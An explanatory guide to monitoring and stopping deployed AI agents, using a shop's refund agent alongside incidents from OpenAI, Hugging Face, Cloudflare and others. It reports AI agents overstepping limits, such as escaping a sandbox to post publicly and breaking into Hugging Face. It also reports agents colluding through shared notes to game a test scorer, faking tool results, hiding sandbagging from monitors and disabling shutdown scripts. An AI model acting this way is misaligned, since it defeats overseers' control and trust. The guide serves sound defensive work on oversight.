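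The VA also tracked the share of high-risk veterans who received palliative care, which relieves the symptoms of serious illness. This share barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020. But the score determined which veterans counted as high-risk. Among the flagged veterans who received palliative care, the share of false positives rose from 61% to 69%.

Kolla and colleagues did not test the VA's newer version, CAN 3.0, so their results don't show whether it performs better. In HMP Global Learning Network's *Ensuring Accuracy in Clinical AI*, Ravi Parikh, one of the study's authors, recommended that health systems decide in advance when to recalibrate or suspend a model. He also suggested monitoring inputs such as missing laboratory results and the use of remote appointments, which might give an earlier sign than outcomes that take 90 days. In the study, 19 inputs had shifted markedly,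 but removing them from the model did not reduce the drift, so an input alarm can be a useful warning without identifying the cause.

A newer model may still have problems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that independent evaluations found poor performance in the first version of a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a maker of hospital software. Epic released a second version in November 2022, trained on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, but also many false alerts and large differences between institutions.

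Regular retraining is another option. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* followed a model for emergency patients through six years of records. The model's average AUC was 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. Retraining every three months brought no further benefit on this measure, with an average of 0.892. Without retraining, the model's forecasts of how many beds the hospital would need became much worse, even though its AUC was higher than the 0.860 in the training data.

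Model performance often declines over time, but not always. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found decline in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets, and cautions that this is not a general failure rate. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* found no sign of drift in a hospital tool over a year of changing COVID-19 rules.

### Systems that alter their own evidence

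A system's decisions sometimes determine whether its operator learns what the correct decision was. If the refund agent refuses an honest claim, the customer may give up, and the shop records a closed case. If the agent pays a dishonest claim, nobody complains. The number of complaints can therefore fall while the agent makes more errors of either kind.

Successful action can also make a correct prediction look wrong. If a doctor sees a veteran's high risk score and arranges care that prevents a hospital stay, the score will count as a false positive. The agent can change its own inputs too, because people adapt to it. If customers discover that it accepts damage claims without a photo, more of them will send such claims.

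The shop can reduce these problems by sending a random 1% of refund requests to staff, who investigate and decide without seeing what the agent would have done. If 12,000 customers ask for a refund each day, that is 120 cases, or four hours of work at two minutes each, and more if the investigations are thorough. After 30 days, the shop would have 3,600 such cases. If the agent's proposed decisions were wrong in 2% of them, the standard error of that rate would be about 0.23 percentage points.

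A hospital can rarely withhold care at random to test a risk score. It can instead record which flagged patients received extra help and report their outcomes separately, but doctors tend to give the most help to the sickest patients, so the comparison remains uncertain.

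## Monitoring and blocking an agent's individual actions

Drift tests can take days to reveal a decline, and they don't stop individual wrong payments. To catch those, the shop has to check actions individually, either before the agent carries them out or soon enough afterwards to limit the damage.

### One refund and its four checks

A customer writes that a mug arrived broken and attaches a photo. The agent looks up the order and requests a $40 refund through the payment tool. Before any money moves, the request goes through up to four checks, starting with those that take the least time and compute.

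The permission check tests only whether the agent is allowed to take an action. For each conversation, the shop gives the agent a credential that covers only that customer's orders and can return money only to the card used for payment. A request to refund somebody else's order fails, whatever reason the agent gives. But the credential permits every refund within those limits, including ones the shop should not make.

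Fixed rules compare the request with the shop's records. The refund can't exceed the price, the order must be less than 30 days old, and the shop must not have refunded it already. The program that applies the rules should look up the order itself, because the agent may pass on the wrong date. These rules catch many mistakes and take almost no computation, but they can't establish whether the mug is broken.

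A classifier or a second model can examine the request together with the conversation and the photo, and might detect that the photo shows a plate. Each check takes about a second, costs money and sometimes gives the wrong answer. Like a model grader, the classifier or second model may also make the same mistakes as the agent.

Finally, a person must approve refunds above $200 and any that the second model flags as doubtful. Staff can phone the customer or check earlier claims, but they may stop paying attention because violations are rare. If 40 of the day's 10,000 refunds breach policy, someone who reviews 200 will see fewer than one violation on average. The shop can test its staff by mixing in a few deliberately wrong requests, which never reach the payment service, and counting how many the staff reject.

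### Checking before or after the action

Checking an action before it runs can prevent harm, but the customer has to wait for the check. If each check takes one second, five actions add five seconds to a conversation, and human approval may add hours. A shop can reduce the delay by having a second model check only actions that change something, such as payments, and not look-ups.

Reviewing an action afterwards adds no delay and can use later information, such as the customer's next message, but it can only limit the harm. If staff review refunds an hour after payment, a fault that makes every refund wrong will have cost $16,700 before they see the first one. Holding payments for an hour avoids this problem, because staff can review the refunds before the money leaves.

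Some actions can't be reversed once they happen. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, that took part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack. The contest's instructions called for a public post on GitHub, and the model spent an hour getting past the sandbox's restrictions to make one. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it.

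### Harmless steps that add up to harm

OpenAI found that checking single actions was not enough for this model. In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When blocked by a scanner, it worked around the scanner in steps that could each look acceptable. The purpose of these steps was explicit in its reasoning and its comments to the user, so anyone who read the whole record could have recognised it.

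The refund agent can face a similar problem even when it isn't trying to get around anything. Suppose a customer changes the e-mail address on an account, then the delivery address, then reports a parcel missing and asks for a replacement. Each request is ordinary, but together they are what a thief might ask for after breaking into somebody's account. Other patterns appear only across conversations, such as 20 accounts asking for replacements to be sent to the same address.

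To review sequences like these, the shop needs logs that it can join together. Each entry should include:

- identifiers for the conversation, customer, order and destination of any payment or parcel
- the task that the work came from, if one agent passes work to another
- what the agent had read before it acted, including documents and stored notes
- the exact request to the tool, and the result as the tool's own server recorded it
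- the time and the manifest's hash
- the result of each check, and the name of anyone who approved or overrode it

Rereading the full history before each action takes a lot of computation in long tasks. Over a task of n steps, the monitor reads n × (n + 1) ÷ 2 steps in total, which is 15 for a conversation with five actions and 20,100 for a task with 200. Checking the longer task every 20 steps reduces the total to 1,100, but the agent can then take up to 19 actions between checks. The shop could use this schedule for look-ups and still review the full history before every payment.

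### What formal runtime verification can guarantee

Fixed rules are more reliable when they have an exact mathematical meaning. In formal runtime verification, an engineer writes a property in a formal language, and a program checks it against each event as the system runs. For example, the shop may require that the agent never refunds an order it has not verified and never refunds the same order twice. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, the requirement to verify first becomes

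always (pay(order) → earlier verified(order))

The program turns both requirements into a small state machine. Each order starts as "unverified", becomes "verified" after a successful look-up, and becomes "paid" after a refund. The monitor blocks a payment request unless the order is "verified".

This guarantees that no order receives two refunds, however long the conversation is and whatever the agent writes. The guarantee holds only if every payment goes through the monitor, its record of events is accurate, and it handles requests for the same order one at a time. If staff can also pay refunds through a separate program, the agent may repeat a refund that the monitor never recorded.

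Blocking works for *safety properties*, which require that something bad never happens, because there is a definite moment when an action would break them. It can't enforce a rule that every approved refund is eventually paid, because the payment may still come however long the customer has waited. The shop can instead require payment within three days, but the monitor must then alert somebody as the deadline approaches, since there is no action to block.

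Formal verification can't check meaning. The shop could add a rule that the agent pays only after a "damage confirmed" event. The monitor can guarantee that this event came before the payment, but a person or a model still has to decide whether the photo shows damage. If that decision is wrong, the agent can pay a refund it shouldn't without breaking the rule. A program can also block any reply that contains another customer's address word for word, but it may miss a reply that describes the house and the street corner.

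### Why most alarms are false

A monitor that judges meaning makes errors, and these matter most when breaches are rare. Of the agent's 500,000 actions a day, suppose 50 breach policy. A monitor catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest:

real alarms = 50 × 0.95 = 47.5

false alarms = 499,950 × 0.005 ≈ 2,500

share of alarms that are real = 47.5 ÷ (47.5 + 2,500) = 1.9%

Staff would read about 53 false alarms for every real one. At two minutes each, the alarms would take 85 hours a day to read, or the full working day of 11 people. If the monitor blocked actions by itself, it would wrongly interrupt about one conversation in 40.

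Catching more breaches barely raises the share of alarms that are real. Even if a monitor caught all 50 breaches, only 2.0% of its alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 10,500.

The shop can also improve the result by adding a second check or narrowing the agent's permissions. The table assumes that 40 of the 50 breaches are wrong refunds and the other ten are look-ups of records the agent does not need. The second check reads only the flagged actions. It confirms 90% of the real breaches among them and wrongly confirms 2% of the false alarms. Narrower permissions prevent the ten unnecessary look-ups.

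| Arrangement | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real | Breaches without an alarm | Staff time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor on all actions | 48 | 2,500 | 1.9% | 2 | 85 hours |
| The same, with a second check | 43 | 50 | 46% | 7 | 3 hours |
| Monitor on refunds only | 38 | 50 | 43% | 12 | 3 hours |
| Monitor on refunds, narrower permissions | 38 | 50 | 43% | 2 | 3 hours |
| All three measures | 34 | 1 | 97% | 6 | 1 hour |

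Narrower permissions are the best addition in this example because they prevent ten breaches without creating any alarms. The second check cuts staff time from 85 hours a day to 3 but lets through about five more breaches a day. The time saved is worth it if each breach is a $40 refund, a total loss of about $200 a day, but not if some breaches disclose personal data. Staff should therefore see every alarm about such disclosures.

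The second check helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the monitor. If both misclassify sarcasm or broken English in the same way, the second check might confirm 40% of the false alarms, leaving 1,000. Only 4% of the remaining alarms would then be real.

The shop also has to check whether its monitor catches 95% of breaches. Staff can do this by giving the monitor 200 test conversations with known breaches. If it catches 190, its measured rate is 95%, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The real rate may be lower, since breaches that staff invent are probably easier to recognise than those nobody has thought of. Staff can't measure the real rate by reading a random sample of unflagged actions, because only about one in 200,000 is a missed breach.

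### OpenAI's monitor for long tasks

OpenAI paused internal access to its long-running model after the failures. Its existing evaluations had not revealed them, so it built new evaluations from them. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, gave users a better view of the model's actions, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. If the model seems to be bypassing a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

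OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI rated all the missed actions as low severity. But one of them was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop, and only a timeout prevented this. The low rating seems to reflect the lucky outcome more than the action itself.

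OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It gave no detection or false-alarm rates, although it said the first version was deliberately cautious and it was still reducing unnecessary interruptions. Leaving the decision to users also has a weakness. They know what they asked for, but they also want the task finished, so they may dismiss a justified warning.

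### Detecting the intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. The same day, its staff found evidence that agents in its cybersecurity tests had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not run its monitors of the models' reasoning on these tests. It disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

The table follows the chronology in OpenAI's technical report and in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

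| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed, and the response |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another on a shared software service during training, and reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know its significance |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network during a test | A security tool raised an alarm; on-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the test need not stop |
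| 4–5 July | Overloaded the software service until it failed | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the service, and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | OpenAI did not recognise the problem until later |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
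| 19 July | Gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | An alarm at 12:03 UTC led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |

OpenAI's alarm came more than eight days after a Hugging Face server first exposed its secrets, and it concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data were safe. It linked the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion, and that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

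Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real security warnings from daily noise, and it detected the attack by connecting several of those warnings. Other models then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that Hugging Face says would usually take days. Commercial models refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish the investigators from attackers, so Hugging Face used an open model on its own machines. An operator that plans to analyse attacks with a model should therefore check beforehand that the model will do it.

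OpenAI's security tool had raised an alarm two weeks before the break-in, but staff decided to let the test continue. A better monitor would not have helped if staff had treated its alarm the same way. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the technical report as describing several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a separate inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The inquiry found that about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, used the shared notes between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. A reviewer with a single transcript could have seen that one agent was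 misbehaving, but would have needed transcripts from many agents to see the scale of the cooperation.

The two reports differ on how reliable those records were. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use. Greenblatt reports that more than 7% of the transcripts contained false tool results that agents had deliberately produced. Both can be true, because an unaltered log can accurately record a false result. The investigators found no successful edits to the original transcripts, and all the false results they saw were obvious trials. Still, the refund shop has good reason to take each payment's result from the payment service's own records.

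### Containment and the monitoring that followed

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it shut down access in several places at once. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by the agents and disabled 311 storage areas used for the agents' notes. OpenAI blocked the test from running and cut most of the research environment's outside connections. By 23 July, it had shut down the known work involving this family of models, but it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. Hugging Face closed the weakness that let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials.

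According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company now requires monitoring of reasoning when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluations. For its Astra models, it requires this monitoring for all tool use. The monitors examine the model's actions and its *chain of thought*, the working notes it writes before acting. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying activity. For the most severe alarms, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

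Under this rule, the activity stops if staff are unsure, which reverses the choice of 27 June. The rule suits research tests, which can wait. If only 2% of alarms are real, staff may pause about 50 harmless tests for each dangerous one, and a customer-service agent could hardly be interrupted that often. Thirty minutes is also long for a fast agent. On 11 July, the agents shared Hugging Face's credentials with one another 26 minutes after a server first disclosed its secrets. OpenAI is therefore developing a way to end tests automatically when staff do not answer. It later also paused some of its training.

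OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, which would have been enough time even under the 30-minute rule. But OpenAI made this assessment after the incident and published no false-alarm rate with it. It had also used what it knew about the incident to improve the monitors for its investigation, so the result may overstate how well they would detect an unfamiliar attack. METR and Redwood's inquiry did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards, so it does not independently confirm OpenAI's claim.

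Anthropic has had incidents of its own, and The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more across all major AI companies. METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically, investigate the most serious ones, and let independent researchers conduct or at least review the investigations.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Monitors that read a model's reasoning work only as long as the reasoning reveals what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning does this less reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it could hide deliberately poor performance in evaluations, and it sometimes evaded the internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI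 found no sign of secret messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. However, the lower count could also mean that the monitor misses more of Astra's misbehaviour. Suppose the monitor catches 90 of 100 cases of misbehaviour by the older model and flags 45 by the newer one. The newer model may have misbehaved 50 times at the same detection rate, or 100 times at a detection rate of 45%. OpenAI's other alignment evaluations support the view that Astra misbehaves less, and the successful evasions came mostly from tests where the model was asked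 to evade monitoring.

OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use by outside customers, which it says takes significant computing power. It also concludes that developers need ways to check alignment that do not depend on the chain of thought. The refund shop is in a better position than a developer studying a model's motives, because its permission check and fixed rules apply to the payment request itself. They work equally well whether the agent's reasoning is honest, misleading or missing.

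Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, a design in which the model passes information through the same layers several times before it produces a word. The model can then do more of its work without written reasoning. Outside experts worried mainly that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. An operator that rents its model has little protection against unreadable reasoning other than such a standard, because the supplier chooses the design.

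## Building, rehearsing and judging a kill switch

An alarm limits damage only if staff can stop the system, and an agent may be running in more places than they expect. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI shut down the work it knew about, but six days later it found one more version of its models running.

According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants operators to be able to halt an agent immediately, and warns that ending the AI process may not be enough. Operators should also be able to restrict the agent's network access quickly and cut its connection to the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates the advice to 20 August 2026 and reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it.

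### Six levels of stopping

The table lists six ways to stop the refund agent, from narrowest to widest. A sub-agent is an agent that handles part of another agent's task. The times are reasonable targets that the shop has to confirm by rehearsal.

| Level | Time to take effect | What keeps running | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable one function, such as refunds for damaged goods | Seconds, if every server rereads its settings | Payments already in the queue; refunds for other reasons | Honest damage claims |
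| Remove one tool, such as the payment tool | Seconds, if the tool's own server rejects the calls | Queued payments; refund promises already sent to customers | Price corrections and anything else that needs the tool |
| Revoke the agent's credentials | Seconds to an hour, depending on how long they stay valid | Jobs that other programs have accepted; any credentials the agent has copied or created | Other programs that share the credentials |
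| End the process and prevent its restart | Seconds to a few minutes | Sub-agents on other machines; queued and scheduled jobs | Every open conversation |
| Cut the network | Seconds to a few minutes | Work on the agent's own machine; requests that outside services have already received | Logs, monitoring and remote access that use the same network |
| Cut access to the model | Seconds | The last action the model requested; ordinary code, which may switch to a backup model | Other services on the same model account, possibly including the monitor |

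The table omits telling the agent to stop because the agent may not obey. Replit's agent deleted a database during a freeze that existed only as an instruction. According to Turner, the NCSC also warns that an agent may lose important constraints during a long task, when software compresses its earlier context to save space. The NCSC advises operators to combine prompts with technical controls.

How quickly revoking a credential takes effect depends on how other systems check it. Some look it up in a central list at every use, so revoking it works at once. Others accept a signed token until it expires. If the agent's tokens last an hour and staff revoke its access just after it receives a new one, a fault that makes every refund wrong could cost another $16,700 before the token expires. A five-minute token would limit this to about $1,400. The NCSC recommends the shortest practical lifetime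 and suggests keeping credentials in a relay outside the agent, as in the sandbox. Staff can then stop the payments by closing the relay.

Ending the agent's process may achieve nothing, because most production systems treat a stopped program as a crash and restart it within seconds. Staff also have to set the software that manages the servers to run zero copies of the agent and disable any scheduled job that would start it again.

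Sub-agents are harder to stop because staff may not know how many there are. One solution is a lease, a permission to act that expires after a minute unless a small separate program renews it. When staff stop the renewals, every sub-agent loses its permission within a minute, including any that staff didn't know about. The tools must reject calls without a valid lease, since a sub-agent might ignore the expiry. But a fault in the lease program also stops every healthy agent.

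The payment queue needs its own stop. If the shop holds each refund for an hour before paying it, the queue contains about 420 refunds worth $16,700. If the shop stops the agent without freezing the queue, it will still pay all of those refunds.

An operator can stop one agent without stopping others only if the agents do not share accounts and machines. The NCSC advises giving each agent its own identity. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, points out that staff can then tell which agent misbehaved and switch off only that one. If a refund agent shares a key with the warehouse software, revoking the key also stops parcels from leaving. Infosecurity Magazine adds that the NCSC recommends keeping the agent's runtime environment separate from its supporting systems and from the model, which gives staff several independent points at which to cut the agent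 off.

The agent's normal network access also affects how precisely staff can cut it. Heaton summarises the four levels in the NCSC's advice:

1. The agent can reach the whole internet.
2. It can reach only approved destinations.
3. It can reach only the model's own service.
4. It has no outside access, and the model runs inside the sandbox.

At level 2, the shop can remove the payment service from the approved list and leave the order database available. At level 1, there is no list, so staff in a hurry would probably have to cut off everything.

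The right level of stop depends on how well staff understand the fault. A narrow stop suits a fault they understand, such as a prompt that omits the 30-day limit. If an agent is using credentials it should not have, staff should cut its network, revoke its credentials and block its model together, because each measure alone leaves something running. Cutting the network before ending the process also preserves the contents of the machine's memory, which investigators may need.

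### Choosing the safe state

Customers still ask for refunds after the stop, so the shop has to decide in advance how to handle them. The known-good version is the simplest safe state if the latest release caused the fault, but it does not help if the fault lies in something both versions use, such as the supplier's model.

The shop could then fall back on a simpler rule. For example, ordinary code could pay refunds under $20 when the warehouse has scanned the returned parcel, and queue all other requests for staff. The rule covers fewer cases than the agent, but its behaviour is predictable. Refusing every refund would best protect the shop's money, but it would harm customers who are owed a refund and may breach their rights.

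A queue for staff works only if there are enough staff to handle the requests. Refund requests arrive at about 500 an hour. Ten employees who take two minutes per request can handle 300 an hour, so a four-hour stop leaves 800 customers waiting. To keep up, the shop would need 17 employees on duty at all hours.

When many machines need human help at once, that help can be delayed, as happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A power cut turned off traffic lights across a large part of the city. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at the dark junctions and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended its service until the next day. Waymo later explained that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. So many requests arrived at once that the responses were delayed. Waymo said it would give the cars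 information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

Stopping to ask is a reasonable safe state for one car on a quiet street. It became harmful when many cars did it together where other drivers and emergency vehicles needed to pass. An operator should therefore test the safe state across the whole system at once, at the busiest time.

Operators also need to choose a safe state for when a check stops working. A system *fails open* if it carries on without the check, and *fails closed* if it blocks everything the check would have examined. Cloudflare said in December 2025 that some services would probably let customers choose between the two. Keeping the last good configuration, which Cloudflare calls *failing stale*, avoids the choice as long as a good copy exists. Old configuration becomes less safe with time, since a week-old list of stolen payment cards omits a week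 of thefts. The shop should set a maximum age for the saved copy.

Suppose the program that applies the shop's fixed rules normally blocks ten wrong refunds an hour, and it breaks for an hour. Failing open would cost about $400, while failing closed would delay about 420 correct refunds. Failing open seems better unless a thief discovers that overloading the program gets every claim paid, which could turn the ten wrong refunds into hundreds. The shop could fail open for refunds below $20 and closed for larger ones. If the check that confirms a customer's identity breaks, the agent should fail closed for all account data. In every case, the agent can keep answering general questions, such as how to pack a return.

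### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

Even a kill switch an operator has used many times can cause an outage. Cloudflare inspects the contents of web requests for attacks before passing them to its customers' websites. In early December 2025, researchers disclosed a serious weakness in React Server Components, software that many websites use. To protect more of the affected sites, Cloudflare began raising the amount of each request it could inspect from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte.

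This increase went through Cloudflare's gradual release system. During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing new security rules did not support the larger size. Nobody needed the tool then, and it did not affect customers' traffic, so they turned it off with a kill switch built to disable misbehaving rules. The kill switch sent its instructions through Cloudflare's instant configuration system, skipping the gradual stages.

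Cloudflare (2025) had used the switch successfully in earlier incidents, and its engineers followed the written procedure. But they had never used it on a rule whose action was "execute". Unlike actions such as "block" or "log", "execute" starts another set of rules, in this case the test rules. The switch correctly skipped that second set, but the program then tried to record the results of the skipped rules in an object that did not exist, and crashed. The fault had been in the code for many years.

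The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network within a minute. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic had recovered by 09:12. Detection took 3 minutes, diagnosis and the decision to reverse the change took 21, and recovery took 1.

The fault affected customers who were still on Cloudflare's older traffic software and used its standard set of security rules. They accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic, and almost every request to their websites returned an error. The newer software is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents this type of error, and it handled the same change without trouble. In the November outage, though, it was the newer software that crashed.

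### Fast stops and gradual changes

A kill switch has to act fast, but a change that reaches every server within seconds skips the canary that might reveal a fault in it. The same speed also helped Cloudflare, because the reversal reached its whole network in about a minute. A slower system would have limited the initial damage but might have delayed the recovery.

The simplest response is to use the fast path only when waiting would cause harm. Cloudflare's testing tool wasn't harming anyone, so engineers could have turned it off on 1% of servers and waited a few minutes. If the affected customers were spread evenly, about 0.28% of traffic would have failed instead of 28%. The engineers would have had to monitor those servers separately to notice the failures.

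For an emergency, the shop can compare the two risks. It should try the stop on a small share first if

chance that the stop itself causes an outage × cost of that outage > cost of waiting

If every refund is wrong, waiting three minutes costs about $830. Suppose a faulty stop would disable the whole agent for 25 minutes and affect about 1,740 conversations. At $5 each, that would cost $8,700, so waiting is worthwhile only if the stop has more than about a 10% chance of causing the outage. The chance is probably much lower for a stop that staff have rehearsed many times, so they should use it without waiting. The outcome is much less certain the first time a stop is used on a new kind of target, which is when Cloudflare's switch failed.

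The shop can learn about those uses before an emergency by testing each of the six levels while an agent is idle, during a conversation and during a payment, for a total of 18 tests. A similar list of tests for Cloudflare would have included using the kill switch on an "execute" rule.

Cloudflare's remedy is to release control settings like the one behind the December outage through Snapstone, its system for gradual configuration releases. The company says configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly "in most cases", so some still may. It has also begun to divide services into independent copies for different groups of customers. Staff can then roll out a stop to one group after another over a minute or two, and halt the rollout if the first group starts to return errors.

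Finding such faults in the code can also reduce the risk. Cloudflare now has AI reviewers check proposed code against a collection of engineering rules it calls the Codex. One rule requires a service to verify that the systems it depends on are in the expected state. Cloudflare says that these rules would have blocked the code behind both the November and the December outages before release. That is plausible because Cloudflare wrote the rules with those two faults in mind, but it is weak evidence of how well the reviewers will find other faults.

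### Why a stop may come too late or fail

A kill switch may depend on the system it is supposed to stop. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products, so a failure of its network could lock engineers out of the tools they needed to repair it. Only a handful of people had emergency access, and it covered few tools. Cloudflare has since built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 important services.

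The refund shop would have the same problem if its switch were a button on an administration page that ran on the agent's servers. An overloaded agent would then make the button unreachable. The shop needs a second way to reach the switch, with a separate login and network connection. Because a thief could also use this route, every use should raise an alarm.

An alarm may also come after the harm has begun. At AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, security monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July 2026 because data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, but a stop cannot recall data that has already left. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said after several such incidents that detection after the event would not be enough. The deletion at PocketOS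 took nine seconds, which was too fast for any stop to catch.

Sometimes the first person to notice a problem is outside the organisation. Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible, so it could not ask OpenAI to stop them. The NCSC wants operators to make their agents' activity easy to trace, for instance by adding identifying information to outgoing messages. This helps only if the operator has someone available to respond when outsiders report a problem.

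Staff may also hesitate to stop a system. OpenAI's on-call staff traced the alarm of 27 June to a test and let the test continue, and Knight Capital's staff looked for the cause of their losses while the router kept trading. In advice from May 2026, reprinted by New Business, the NCSC recommends that before operators connect an agent to real systems, they decide who can stop it. Those people should have the power and an incentive to intervene.

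Calculating the costs in advance can make the decision easier. Pausing refunds for 30 minutes would delay about 250 requests. If each delay costs the shop $2 in extra work, an unnecessary pause costs $500. If the fault is real and would otherwise continue for those 30 minutes, the pause saves $8,300. Staff should therefore pause refunds when they think there is more than a 6% chance that the fault is real, so most of their pauses could turn out to be unnecessary. If a manager criticises somebody for an unnecessary pause, the next person will wait before pausing refunds.

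Restarting the agent can cause a second failure. Suppose the agent can handle 100 conversations a minute and normally receives 69. A one-hour stop leaves about 4,170 conversations waiting, and

time to clear them = conversations waiting ÷ (capacity − new arrivals)

which is about 2 hours and 15 minutes. If every customer's chat window also tries to reconnect once every five minutes, it adds more than 800 requests a minute and may overload the agent before it clears anything. The chat windows should wait longer after each failed attempt, by a partly random amount so that they do not all return together.

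The backlog can also trip the shop's other safeguards. After a two-hour stop, about 830 refunds are waiting and another 420 arrive in the next hour. Together they exceed the limit of 1,000 refunds an hour, so refunds would stop again. Staff should release the waiting refunds gradually and keep the limit in place. If they have repaired the agent, the repaired version is a new release and should start with a small canary.

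Some software is outside the operator's control. CrowdStrike, for example, could not restore crashed computers by withdrawing its faulty file. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot switch off the copies that others have downloaded. If an outside supplier runs the refund agent, the shop may be unable to end the agent's process, but it can revoke the agent's access to orders and payments. Code that an agent has written and installed keeps running after the agent stops, so staff need a record of everything the agent has installed or scheduled.

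### Keeping the switch out of the agent's reach

In laboratory experiments, some language models have altered or disabled a script that was about to shut them down, sometimes even when they had been instructed to allow the shutdown. The agent must therefore not have permission to change or disable the kill switch.

Staff should deny an infrastructure repair agent permission to restart anything they have stopped deliberately, even if it has no tendency to resist shutdown. A repair agent looks for stopped services and starts them again. If staff stop a refund agent, the repair agent may mistake this for an outage and restart it within a minute.

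The program that operates the kill switch should run under a separate account and on separate machines, and the agent should not be able to read its settings. The agent must also be unable to create administrator accounts, because it might use one to reverse a stop. OpenAI's agents created such accounts in July. In its August advice, the NCSC warns that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them, and recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of each. Operators should therefore test whether a stop can be undone with the agent's own credentials.

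### A rehearsal plan for the refund agent

The shop should first rehearse each stop in its sandbox, then on 1% of live traffic, and finally on the whole service at a quiet hour. At the average request rate, a five-minute pause in refunds would delay about 42 requests and cost roughly $80. The NCSC suggests running agent experiments during office hours at first, when more people are available to intervene. The same timing suits early drills, but some later ones should take place at night and without warning.

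| Drill | The shop passes if |
|---|---|
| Disable refunds | The payment service receives no new refund after 60 seconds, and the agent still answers questions |
| Freeze the queue | None of 20 test payments leaves, and all 20 appear on the list of held payments |
| Revoke credentials | Every system rejects the agent's keys within five minutes, including in open sessions, and the warehouse software keeps working |
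| End the process | No copy restarts within 15 minutes, and no sub-agent acts after the first minute |
| Cut the network and the model | Staff can still read the logs and reach the controls, and no backup model takes over |
| Block the normal login | The person on call stops the agent by the second route within five minutes |
| Try to undo the stop with the agent's credentials | Every attempt fails and raises an alarm |
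| Send a realistic false alarm at night | The person on call decides within five minutes |
| Restart | No customer receives two refunds, and the backlog clears without exceeding the hourly limit |

The shop should take the times from the payment service's records, because queued payments may still go out after the agent's log shows it has stopped sending requests. Staff should also write down the last action that got through after each stop, since this often reveals an unlisted dependency.

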